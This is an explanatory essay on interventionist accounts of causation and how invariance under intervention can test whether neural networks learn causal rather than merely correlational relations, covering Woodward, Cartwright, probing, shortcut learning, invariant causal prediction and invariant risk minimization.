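# Invariance under intervention as a test of causal knowledge in neural networks

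## Background: correlation, causation and what a network learns from data

Philosophers who write about causation often start with the example of a barometer. When the air pressure over a region drops, the barometer's reading falls, and soon afterwards a storm arrives. A log of readings and storms would therefore show that a low reading is a good sign of bad weather. But moving the needle by hand neither causes a storm nor prevents one. The air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, and the reading has no effect on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes the example from Richard Jeffrey, who published it in 1969.

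On interventionist accounts of causation, a relation between two things is causal if it still holds when someone deliberately changes the first, whereas a mere correlation does not. Philosophers and statisticians developed this criterion for relations in the world, such as those between pressure and storms or between drugs and recovery. A further question is whether a neural network, a computer program that learns to predict from examples, could know that a relation is causal in this sense, and how anyone would find out.

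### Seeing a value and setting it

The log of readings and storms is observational data, recorded without anyone interfering with the system. We can use it for prediction by estimating P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among the cases in which X turned out to equal x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a separate expression, P(Y | do(X = x)), for the probability of Y when someone has set X to x from outside.

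The two can differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example with the same structure, in which a potassium deficiency causes a woman both to eat bananas and to get migraines. We can use its numbers for the weather example. Let Z = 1 mean that the air pressure is low, X = 1 that the reading is low, and Y = 1 that there is a storm. Pressure is low on 20% of days. On those days, a low reading and a storm each have probability 0.9. On all other days, each has probability 0.1.

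A low reading then has probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and a low reading together with a storm has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.17. The probability of a storm given a low reading is therefore P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.17 / 0.26 ≈ 0.65, compared with about 0.12 given a normal reading.

Suppose somebody seals the barometer in an airtight box and forces it to show a low reading, an example that *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) uses to explain interventions. The pressure outside is still low on 20% of days, so the probability of a storm is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. This is the share of stormy days in the year, and forcing a normal reading gives the same probability. But if someone could set the outside pressure low, storms would follow with probability 0.9, as they do when it falls by itself.

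Moving the needle by hand is no guarantee of a proper intervention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out, an experimenter might watch the air pressure and choose to set the dial to match it, and the correlation with storms would then survive. Letting a randomising device pick the setting removes the problem. (The philosopher James Woodward's formal conditions on an intervention exclude this case and some subtler ones.)

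Observational data can sometimes expose a spurious correlation without an experiment. Among days with the same pressure, the barometer reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm, which is 0.9 on low-pressure days whatever the reading. Philosophers say that the pressure "screens off" the reading from the storm. But this check is possible only if someone thought to record the pressure. A log that contains only readings and storms is indistinguishable from one made in a world where barometer readings cause storms.

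### Structural causal models

A structural causal model gives, for each variable, a function that computes it from its direct causes. Three lines are enough for the barometer:

- Z := U₁ (air pressure)
- X := f(Z, U₂) (reading)
- Y := g(Z, U₃) (storm)

The U terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as friction in the dial or the humidity of the air. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so we cannot rearrange a line as we would an ordinary equation. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the graph X ← Z → Y, with no arrow between X and Y.

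An intervention replaces one function and leaves the others alone. Replacing the second line with X := x₀ forces the reading to the value x₀. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the same operation on the graph as removing every arrow that points into X. The third line does not contain X, so the storm does not change. Replacing the first line with Z := z₀ changes an input to both other lines, so the reading and the storm both change. This requires that one mechanism can be changed without changing the rest, an empirical assumption that may be false for a given system.

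Such a model contains more than any log of its variables can reveal. *Causation and Manipulability* has a short algebraic demonstration, here with new letters. Take three measured quantities A, B and C, where

- B = aA + U
- C = bA + cB + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives C = dA + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The new equation for C has the same solutions as the old one, so the two systems imply the same correlations among A, B and C. But if a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, an experimenter who raises B by one unit raises C by three in the first system and has no effect on C in the second, where C depends on A with weight 7. It is therefore impossible to tell which system is correct from records of A, B and C alone, however many there are.

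*Causal Models* lists theorems showing that, under some assumptions, the observed probabilities do almost always determine the direction of every arrow. This holds, for instance, when the functions are nonlinear and the disturbances are additive and independent of one another. The rewritten system above breaks the independence condition, since U appears in both of its lines. Such assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the log.

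### Training, activations and probes

A neural network processes an input, such as an image or a sentence, as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a new list. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the input as a⁽⁰⁾ and each later layer as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), with the last layer as the output. The values of the internal units are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

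Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. A program feeds in an example, compares the output with the recorded answer and computes an error. It then calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats the process with more examples, usually from a very large collection. Nobody writes the resulting rule. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". To check that the network has not just memorised its examples, developers hold back some of the data from training and measure the error on it.

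To learn what a network's activations contain, researchers often use a probe, a second and much smaller model. They run the network, which stays unchanged, on inputs whose properties they already know (which words are nouns, say). They then store the activations h of one layer and fit a formula such as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are the probe's own weights and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new inputs, one can decode the property from that layer. A flexible probe may do well merely because it can fit anything, so researchers often train it again on random labels and compare the two accuracies. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

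A good probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. Barez and colleagues give two reasons why information a probe finds might not be used. The probe may have detected a correlate, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, or later layers may ignore what the probe found. Joshi and colleagues place probing on the lowest rung of what Pearl calls the ladder of causation, which concerns whether A goes with B. A higher rung concerns whether changing A changes B. Probe results are observational data about the inside of a network, so the decoded property may help produce the output or may only correlate with it.

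### Why a low error does not settle the matter

Training reduces an average error over recorded cases. That error depends on which inputs occurred with which answers, not on what would happen under an intervention. Two rules that give the same answers on the recorded cases therefore get the same score. For example, if barometers never erred, a forecaster who read the dial would be right and wrong on the same days as one who measured the air pressure directly.

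With the imperfect barometer above, the scores do differ. The dial reader is wrong on 18% of days and the other forecaster on 10%. But selecting for low error favours reliable signs, whether or not they are causes. A telegram reporting that a storm has just hit the next town upwind might be more accurate than both forecasters, even though it doesn't cause the weather.

Xia (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, showed that even an arbitrarily expressive network cannot predict the effects of interventions from observational data alone, and then built causal structure into the network as an extra assumption. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) concludes that testing a finished model on observational data cannot distinguish one that has learned P(Y | X) from one that has learned P(Y | do(X)).

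A widely used collection of true and fake news articles provides a practical example. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines this collection, which contains 21,417 genuine articles from the newswire Reuters and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The publisher corresponds to air pressure in the earlier example, because it shapes an article's style and, in this collection, also determines its label. Style therefore predicts falsehood, although rewriting a false story in the style of Reuters would leave it false. Verma argues that because no publisher appears on both sides, a rule based on content and a rule based on style have the same error on the data. Strictly, this requires both rules to sort the collection equally well, but the style rule is so nearly perfect that a content rule could do little better. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, reached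 an F1 score of 0.9993 on randomly held-out articles. F1 combines the share of articles flagged as fake that are actually fake with the share of fakes caught, and a perfect score is 1.

Such a score is weak evidence of how a network will perform under a distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it meets later. In the textbook case, a classifier recognises cows in ordinary photographs but misses them on beaches, which suggests that it had been relying on the grass (*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, 2026). Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a causal definition, in which a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the answer is not causal and which becomes unreliable once the process that produces the data changes.

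Verma trained models on some news topics and tested them on others. DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on held-back articles from the training topics but 0.2592 on the new topics, where it labelled nearly everything fake. The raw figure overstates the drop, because fakes made up only 12% of the new articles, compared with 46% in the random split. With the proportions matched, DistilBERT scored 0.689. A much simpler model based on word counts, which was slightly weaker on the training topics, scored 0.943 on the new ones after the same adjustment. In a further test on LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, DistilBERT ranked true and false claims hardly better than chance. The LIAR texts differ in length as well as source, and results from one pretrained model may not hold for others. Even so, the ordinary test scores gave no sign of these problems.

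New data do not always expose a shortcut, either. When Verma divided the same collection by date, DistilBERT scored 0.9922 on the later articles, presumably because the publishers had stayed the same and so had the link between style and label. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) isolates the effect mathematically. With the training data fixed, the same learned shortcut causes failure on test data where its correlation with the answer has turned negative (−0.30), but not where the correlation is still strongly positive (0.70). Success on changed data is therefore evidence about the rule a network has learned only if the change broke the correlation behind the suspected shortcut.

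Behaviour alone also doesn't show which rule a network has learned. Barez and colleagues note that two models can produce the same outputs from the same inputs in radically different ways, one robust and the other relying on a shortcut. To tell whether a learner follows the cause or a correlate, one could change its surroundings so that the two no longer vary together, and see whether what it learned still works. One could also change the network's activations and observe the output. Both tests require first specifying which changes count as interventions and how many of them a causal relation has to hold under.

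## Woodward's account of interventions and invariance

Many philosophers of science have held that every explanation appeals to a law of nature and that a law has no exceptions. Biology and economics have few such laws, yet they seem to explain a good deal. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) proposed instead that a generalisation explains something if it correctly describes how one thing would change if we changed another. To make this precise, he had to say which changes count as interventions and under how many of them a relation must continue to hold.

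### Four conditions on an intervention

Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y, and some process I changes X. Let G be the generalisation under test, which claims that Y depends on X in a certain way. Woodward counts I as an intervention if it meets four conditions:

- M1: I gives X a different value from the one it would otherwise have had, and the change is entirely due to I.
- M2: According to G, this change in X makes a difference to Y.
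- M3: I affects Y only through X, if at all, and leaves Y's dependence on its other causes as it was. Whatever caused I must also affect Y only through X.
- M4: I has no correlation with other causes of Y.

M3 and M4 make an exception for causes of Y that lie on the path from I through X to Y. In a drug trial, for example, X is whether a patient gets the drug, Y is whether the patient recovers, and I is the experimenter's assignment of patients to groups. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the assignment will correlate with the bacterium's death, which is a cause of recovery. This correlation is harmless because the bacterium's death is part of how the drug causes recovery.

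M1 fails for a patient who would have taken the drug anyway. M2 requires only that the hypothesis predict a difference between taking the drug and not taking it, so the hypothesis that the drug works satisfies it. M3 rules out a placebo effect. Patients who learn that they are in the treatment group may become hopeful and recover for that reason, while those in the control group become discouraged. The assignment then affects recovery by a route other than the drug. Researchers who edit a network's activations run a similar risk, since an edit may change more than the quantity they meant to set. M4 rules out a treatment group that was healthier from the start.

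In the barometer example, G is the claim that a low reading causes a storm and a high one prevents it, so moving the dial from high to low meets M1 and M2. But lowering the reading by lowering the air pressure over the whole region would also cause a storm directly, which violates M3. Setting the dial to match the observed pressure would violate M4. To randomise the setting, Woodward uses a random number generator to select high or low, moves the dial there and drives a nail through it. The correlation between the reading and storms then disappears, as it did when the barometer was in its airtight box.

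Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, included M4 because he thinks two things can vary together even though neither affects the other and they have no common cause. M4 can otherwise look redundant, since a correlation between I and another cause of Y would normally have a causal explanation that M3 already forbids. The 1997 list had three conditions, none of which corresponded to M2.

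None of the conditions refers to people, so a natural process that meets them is also an intervention, which is what scientists mean by a natural experiment. The later version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is stricter in that it requires I to be the only cause of X. The same entry describes looser, "soft" interventions, which add a source of variation to X without removing its usual causes, as when an experiment gives people random amounts of money on top of their normal income.

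### Invariance and its domain

A relation is invariant if it would continue to hold as other things change, and the range of changes it survives is its domain of invariance. This doesn't mean that the variables keep their values. Suppose a plant's height follows the equation Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where X₁ is water, X₂ is fertiliser and U covers everything else. If the equation is invariant under watering, an extra amount ΔX₁ of water raises the height by a₁ΔX₁, and both coefficients stay as they were. (Statisticians have turned the idea into a search method, looking for relations that stay the same across data from several environments.)

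Woodward separates two kinds of change that a relation might survive. The first affects background conditions, meaning everything that doesn't appear in the relation. Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², would still hold if we repainted the two masses, gave them an electrical charge or if the stock market fell. The second kind affects the variables in the relation itself. If we halve the distance r, the force quadruples, as the formula requires.

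Only invariance under intervention can separate causes from accidents, because accidental generalizations also hold under many background changes. Woodward's example is the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes. If true, it would remain true if Mars were somewhere else or China had different leaders. The correlation between barometer readings and storms is also stable under many such changes. Similarly, the link between style and label in Verma's fake-news collection was stable when only the date changed.

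To test the statement about the coins by intervention, we have to read it as claiming that putting a coin into the pocket makes it a dime. M2 requires a coin that isn't already a dime. If we put in a penny, it stays a penny, so the statement fails the test. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, passes the corresponding test. If we heat a gas from 300 to 330 kelvin in a rigid container, its pressure rises by 10%, as the law predicts.

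Generality and freedom from exceptions can't replace this test. No man who takes birth control pills gets pregnant, but a man who stops taking them won't get pregnant either. Conversely, if Clinton's pocket turned pennies into dimes, the statement about his coins would be invariant, even though it concerns one man on one day.

### Active and passive counterfactuals

Philosophers have often tried to tell laws from accidents by asking which of them support counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if things were different. The barometer is a problem case for this test. Suppose that air pressure always determines both the reading and the weather. On what Woodward calls the passive interpretation, a storm would occur if the reading were falling, because a falling reading would mean that the pressure had dropped. On the active interpretation, an intervention makes the "if" clause true.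 If someone pushed the needle down, that would not bring a storm. Woodward holds that only active counterfactuals matter for causal explanation. The contrast resembles the one between P(Y | X = x) and P(Y | do(X = x)).

In a second example, a museum hangs all its paintings by Sisley in room 18. A visitor in room 17 asks whether a certain picture is a Sisley, and the guide replies that if it were, it would be in room 18. The guide's reasoning is sound, but the pattern it relies on would no longer hold if somebody carried a Sisley into room 17. A person who had memorised the catalogue could answer every question like the visitor's without knowing what moving a picture would do.

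The example is less clear-cut than Woodward makes it. If attendants always carried stray Sisleys back to room 18, the relation would still hold under that intervention, at least until the museum changed its policy. By his definition, it would then be invariant over a very small domain.

### Degrees of invariance

Woodward counts a relation as invariant only if interventions on its variables make sense and it holds under at least some of them. Requiring it to hold under all of them would exclude even good physical laws. For example, the ideal gas law fails at extremely high pressures, and Maxwell's equations fail at scales where quantum effects become important.

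Above this threshold, invariance comes in degrees. Woodward takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 imagined someone driving a car on a flat, dry road and measuring how its maximum speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. The relation holds as the driver presses the pedal by different amounts, so it is causal, and it may be all the driver needs. But a hill, a head wind or clean spark plugs would change it, and pressing too hard would break the pedal. The engineering principles behind the car hold in all these cases. Anything that disrupted those principles would also disrupt the pedal relation, so the changes under which the pedal relation holds are a proper subset of those under which the principles hold.

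The ideal gas law stands in the same relation to van der Waals's equation, which for one mole of gas is (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT. The constant a reflects the attraction between molecules, and b reflects their size. Both corrections become negligible when the volume is large, leaving PV = RT. They matter at smaller volumes, where van der Waals's equation still holds in at least some cases in which the ideal gas law fails.

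Often neither of two domains of invariance contains the other, and Woodward asks which changes matter in the field concerned. The Phillips curve, for example, describes a historical trade-off in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. The economist Robert Lucas argued that it would not survive a government's attempt to exploit it, because unemployment would return to its previous level once employers and workers came to expect higher prices. Economists regard this as a serious failure, but it doesn't trouble them that nuclear war would also break the relation.

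A relation that is invariant only over a small domain can still be useful. The political scientist Eric Veblen studied coverage in the *Manchester Union Leader*, a New Hampshire newspaper, from 1960 to 1972. A change from below-average to above-average coverage was associated with a 22 percent increase in the vote for the paper's candidate. On Woodward's reading, calling this relation causal means that the paper could have changed votes in that place and period by changing its coverage. The relation need not hold for other newspapers, or even for this very conservative one if it had begun to endorse liberals.

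Whether a generalization holds under a change can depend on how the change comes about as well as on its size. A spring obeys Hooke's law, F = −kX, over small extensions X, but not if the pull deforms the metal, even if a gentler pull could extend the spring just as far. Maxwell's equations, by contrast, hold within their domain however the charges and fields came to have their values.

A person can use a relation without knowing the exact limits of its domain. A nineteenth-century physicist could explain electrical phenomena with Maxwell's equations despite false beliefs about where they fail, as long as the physicist knew that the case at hand was inside the domain. Woodward therefore keeps the description of the domain separate from the relation. Physicists expect general relativity to fail below a tiny distance called the Planck length. Adding "above the Planck length" to its equations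 might remove every exception, but physicists still wouldn't learn from this what happens below that length. By this standard, a learner could know a causal relation and still be wrong about its limits.

### Circularity

The conditions on an intervention are stated in causal terms, so using interventions to explain causation looks circular. Woodward accepts that his account can't reduce causation to anything non-causal, but he denies that the circle is vicious, because none of the conditions presupposes an answer about the relation being tested. To know that nailing the dial is an intervention, we need to know that the nail fixes the needle, that hammering has no effect on the weather and that the random number generator is independent of the air pressure. We can know all this without knowing whether readings cause storms. Even M3 requires only that any effect of I on Y goes through X, not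 that there is such an effect.

He adds that people do discover causes by experiment. That would be impossible if they had to know the answer before they could recognise an intervention.

This is a good answer for any single experiment. It also means that, as Woodward puts it, "to test some causal claims we must assume the truth of others." Anyone who tests a neural network by intervening on it likewise has to know something about how the intervention works.

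The account is also substantive enough to conflict with its rivals. It implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause the plant's death, since watering would have changed the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with theories that require a cause to pass energy or momentum to its effect through a continuous process, and so rule out omissions as causes.

### Cartwright's theorems and the toaster

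Interventions on a structural causal model rely on modularity, the assumption that one mechanism can change without the rest changing. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks many causal systems are not modular. *Modularity* (Cartwright, 2001) distinguishes two versions of the assumption. Under the first, for any effect in a system, there could be a second system with the same laws except for those governing that effect. Under the second, which she attacks, each effect has a cause of its own that can set it to any value without changing the other effects. She calls linear, deterministic systems with this second property "epistemically convenient" because they are easy to experiment on.

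For these systems she can prove that the interventionist test works. Take a true equation that expresses one quantity as a weighted sum of others plus a remainder uncorrelated with them:

xₖ = Σⱼ aₖⱼxⱼ + Ψₖ

We vary the private cause of one quantity on the right and hold every other private cause fixed. The equation is causally correct if and only if the changes satisfy Δxₖ = Σⱼ aₖⱼΔxⱼ for all such variations. The proof assumes several things about causal laws, for example that two quantities never cause each other and that quantities are functionally related only if causal laws make them so.

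The theorem can be hard to apply because, as Cartwright notes, we have to know how the quantities on the right of an equation affect one another before we can say what it predicts. Suppose a plant's height is correctly given by 2 × water + 3 × fertiliser + a remainder, and each extra unit of water washes away half a unit of fertiliser. One more unit of water then raises the height by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A gardener who didn't know about the washing would expect a rise of 2 and reject the correct equation. This problem doesn't arise if none of the quantities affects any other. It also doesn't arise if we test a complete set of hypotheses, one for each quantity, because if every predicted change occurs, all the hypotheses are correct.

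In a separate paper on invariance, Cartwright adds that her theorems don't require anyone to set a quantity at will. It is enough if nature allows the right kinds of variation.

Many systems are not modular, meaning that their parts cannot be changed separately. Cartwright's example is a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves forward, pushing the rack open and breaking the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it moves exactly as the lever does, and nothing inside the toaster moves the rack alone. Yet the lever plainly causes the rack to move. Cartwright also imagines a bomb that no one can defuse, and a device sealed in a vacuum so that nobody can alter one step inside it without altering them all. If causation required modularity, either such devices would be impossible or their parts would not cause one another to do anything.

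She suggests, following the philosopher Arthur Fine, that her opponents have confused a good way of testing a causal claim with what makes the claim true. Other tests are just as good. Suppose a switch raises X by 2 units and Y by 10, and some of the increase in Y comes through routes that bypass X. An experimenter who knows that these routes contribute 4 units can subtract them and conclude that each unit of X adds 3 to Y. In a clean intervention the side routes contribute 0, but the experimenter has to know that too.

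Woodward had already answered a version of the charge from an anonymous referee. He replied that we have no independent account of what it is for X to cause Y, so behaviour under interventions can't be merely a test for something else. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that interventionism requires only that there be a fact about what would happen under the intervention, even if no one can carry it out. It also allows other tests, since observational data can support a claim about what an intervention would do.

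This deals with the sealed device, because we can often say what would happen if one step inside it changed. The toaster is a harder case. Pushing the lever is enough to show that it moves the rack, but to find out what the rack does on its own, we have to imagine removing the bolt, and then we are asking about a different machine.

Testing whether a cause acts directly may require more than one intervention. Suppose Z = 2X and Y = 3Z − 6X. The direct effect of X on Y and its effect through Z cancel out, so changing X alone makes no difference to Y. To reveal the direct effect, an experimenter has to hold Z fixed with a second intervention while changing X. This experiment is impossible if nothing can hold Z fixed.

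In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) granted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their earlier argument for the causal Markov condition. Roughly, this condition says that a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything except its effects. They reconstructed the argument but did not try to answer all her criticisms of the link between causation and manipulation. The toaster example is still a good reason to check each system for modularity instead of assuming it.

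### Variables that cannot be changed separately

Some causes cannot be changed without also affecting the outcome by another route. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any process that shifted the moon by moving another massive body would probably affect the tides directly too, contrary to M3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward answers that we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. That is enough to make the causal claim true, even if no physical process could bring the change about.

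The answer doesn't help when the change makes no sense. Woodward imagines a variable with the values trout, kitten and raven. Since we have no coherent idea of turning a raven into a trout, M1 cannot be applied. On this view, we should replace the claim that being a raven causes blackness with one about the genes and biochemistry of pigment, which we do know how to change. Other philosophers find the original claim acceptable and count its exclusion against the theory.

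A harder problem concerns quantities made up of other quantities. The temperature of a gas supervenes on the motion of its molecules, meaning that the temperature can't change unless the motion does. So whatever raises the temperature also changes the motion, which is itself a cause of the pressure. Read strictly, the conditions on an intervention seem to rule out any intervention on temperature with respect to pressure, even though heating a gas was supposed to be a model case.

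Baumgartner argues in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* that, under Woodward's theory, no large-scale property can influence the effects of the small-scale properties it supervenes on. If the mind supervenes on the brain, for instance, a belief could never cause an arm to move.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments make mistaken assumptions about what we should hold fixed. We can reasonably ask an experimenter to keep the volume of the gas constant while heating it, but not to keep the molecules moving exactly as before. That is impossible, so failing to do it tells us nothing about what temperature causes. The reply is plausible for temperature, but it needs a rule for deciding which variables need not be held fixed, and a rule that exempts too many might count some variables as causes when they are not. The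 dispute has continued, and Gebharter (2024) cites contributions from 2010 to 2023. The dispute also bears on neural networks, because a property that a network represents across many activations cannot change while all those activations stay the same.

### Stability across background conditions

Although background changes can't separate causes from accidents, they affect how people judge causes. Knobe's blog post *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes Samantha, who lives in a racist society. Her genes give her dark skin, so other people deny her an education and she never learns to read. In Knobe's model of the example, racism is present with probability 0.99. A person with the genes for dark skin becomes literate with probability 0.05 if there is racism and 0.9 if there is none. For a person without those genes, the probability is 0.9 either way.

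Intervening on the genes would therefore greatly change the probability of literacy, which is 0.9 without them and 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.06 with them. Yet most people would resist saying that Samantha's genes caused her illiteracy.

In a comment on Knobe's post, Woodward agrees that the case meets his minimal condition for causation. He attributes our reluctance to call the relation causal to its instability, since it would disappear in a society without racism. Heritability, a common statistical measure of genetic influence, does not reflect this instability. In Samantha's society, the heritability of illiteracy would be close to its maximum of 1.

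People can't consider every possible change in the background, and they don't always think of the most likely ones. A society without racism has a probability of only 0.01 in the model, but it is the first alternative most readers will think of. Knobe reports that the chance of someone thinking of a possibility x is roughly proportional to F(x)e^(V(x)/t), where F(x) is how frequent the person believes x to be, V(x) is how good they think it would be, and t sets how strongly value counts.

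Woodward accepts that moral values influence which changes people attend to, and that in science the concerns of a particular discipline can too. But he maintains that whether a relation would continue to hold under a given change is an objective matter. Two people could therefore agree about exactly which changes a relation would hold under and still disagree about whether to call it causal, because they have different changes in mind.

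## Finding invariant relations in data from several environments

Woodward's test depends on what would happen under an intervention, but statisticians often have only recorded data. The data may come from several environments, such as different hospitals, years or experimental conditions, and some mechanisms may differ between them. A relation that stays the same while other mechanisms change has passed something close to an intervention test, even if nobody planned the changes.

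Suppose a structural causal model generates the data and we want to predict Y. If an environment replaces the functions for other variables but not the function for Y, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same. The distribution of Y given anything else, such as an effect of Y or only some of its causes, may change. This suggests keeping only the predictors whose relation to Y is the same in every environment.

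### Predicting from a cause and from an effect

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the rule with three variables. With slightly different numbers, their model is

- X₁ := noise of variance 1
- Y := X₁ + noise of variance 1
- X₂ := Y + noise of variance t

We can think of X₁ as rainfall in the hills, Y as the level of a river and X₂ as the reading of a gauge in the river, each measured as a deviation from its average. A good gauge has a small t.

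The best straight-line prediction of Y from X₂ has slope Cov(Y, X₂)/Var(X₂) = 2/(2 + t). This slope is 0.8 for a good gauge (t = 0.5) and 0.5 for a poor one (t = 2). The slope of Y on X₁ is 1 in both cases.

With the good gauge, the reading predicts the river level better than rainfall does. Its mean squared error is 2 − 2²/2.5 = 0.4, compared with 1 for rainfall. If someone instead sets the reading at random, with the same variance of 2.5, the error of the predictor 0.8X₂ rises to 2 + 0.8² × 2.5 = 3.6. This is worse than always predicting the average level, which has an error of 2. The error of the rainfall predictor stays at 1.

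A forecaster could also use both X₁ and X₂. The best weights are t/(1 + t) on X₁ and 1/(1 + t) on X₂. For the good gauge, these are 1/3 and 2/3, and the error is only 1/3. For the poor gauge, they are 2/3 and 1/3. A model trained for accuracy on data from the good gauge will therefore rely heavily on X₂.

The river's level (Y) causes the gauge's reading (X₂), so changing the reading does not change the level. This differs from the barometer and the storm, neither of which causes the other. Because Y and X₂ are causally related, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) avoid the word "spurious" in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*.

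### Invariant causal prediction

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned the rule into a statistical procedure that starts with a list of candidate causes of Y and data from at least two environments.

1. For every subset S of the candidates, including the empty one, test whether a single linear regression of Y on S fits all the environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors. Discard S if the test rejects this at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
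2. Return the candidates that belong to every remaining subset.

One version of the test fits a regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment. The user doesn't need to know which variables differ between environments, or why.

Let S* be the set of true direct causes and Ŝ the set that the procedure returns. The procedure guarantees that P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α. Since S* satisfies the hypothesis, the test rejects it with probability at most α. Ŝ contains only the candidates common to all sets that the test does not reject, so Ŝ ⊆ S* whenever S* is not rejected.

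The procedure protects against naming false causes but can miss real ones. Suppose we have data from the good gauge and the poor gauge. {X₂} fails because its slope changes, and {X₁, X₂} fails because its weights change. {X₁} passes, but so does the empty set, because changing the gauge doesn't affect the river, whose level has variance 2 in both environments. No candidate belongs to both surviving sets, so the procedure returns no causes. As Peters and colleagues note, intervening on an effect of Y only rules out that effect as a cause.

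Now suppose the second environment has the same good gauge but more variable rainfall, with variance 4. The variance of the river's level rises to 5, so the empty set fails. {X₂} fails because its slope rises to 5/5.5 ≈ 0.91. {X₁} passes, and so does {X₁, X₂}, whose weights do not depend on the rainfall's variance. X₁ is the only candidate in both sets that pass, so the procedure correctly returns it.

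Peters and colleagues prove more general results for linear models with normally distributed noise. The procedure can find all the causes of Y if, for each variable other than Y, some environment sets that variable alone to a value different from its usual mean. A single intervention is almost always enough if it changes a cause of Y that all the other causes directly affect.

"Almost always" excludes coincidences. For example, let Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + other noise, so that A cancels out of Y. If A and the other noise have the same distribution with mean 0, then setting either A or B to 0 leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. The empty set therefore passes, and the procedure finds neither cause.

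In an application to gene-knockout experiments, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty set failed the test. The difference between the two kinds of data was no longer significant given the activity of another gene, YPL273W. YPL273W therefore remains a possible cause, although the procedure would return it only if every other set that passed the test also contained it.

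The guarantee requires that no environment changes the function for Y itself, and the basic version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. The number of subsets is also a problem, because 20 candidates have more than a million. According to *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025), existing methods for finding invariant predictors in general still rely on explicit or implicit exhaustive searches. The paper proposes a relaxed method that is faster but somewhat less statistically accurate.

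### Invariant risk minimization

For a photograph, there is no useful list of candidate causes. The data consist of pixels, and nobody would say that a particular pixel causes the label "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let a network construct its own variables. They divide it into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the error in environment e, the objective is to

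minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, such that, in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

If 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another stood on grass, a network that relies on grass to recognise cows would violate the constraint, because the best way to use grass as a cue would differ between the two countries.

With squared error, the constraint requires the average of Y for given features to be the same in every environment. This is weaker than the requirement in invariant causal prediction, which also compares the spread of the errors across environments. If the only difference were that the river was more erratic in one environment, invariant causal prediction would reject rainfall as a predictor, but invariant risk minimization would keep it.

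The objective is hard to compute, since checking the constraint means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. In the practical version, called IRMv1, Φ produces the prediction itself and a penalty replaces the constraint:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here w is a number that multiplies every prediction. If the derivative isn't 0, scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in that environment. For the predictor 0.8X₂, the derivative is 0 with the good gauge but 1.92 with the poor one, where smaller predictions would reduce the error. For the predictor X₁, it is 0 with both gauges. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

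To test the method, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, red or green. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its final label at most 75% of the time. The colour matched the final label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

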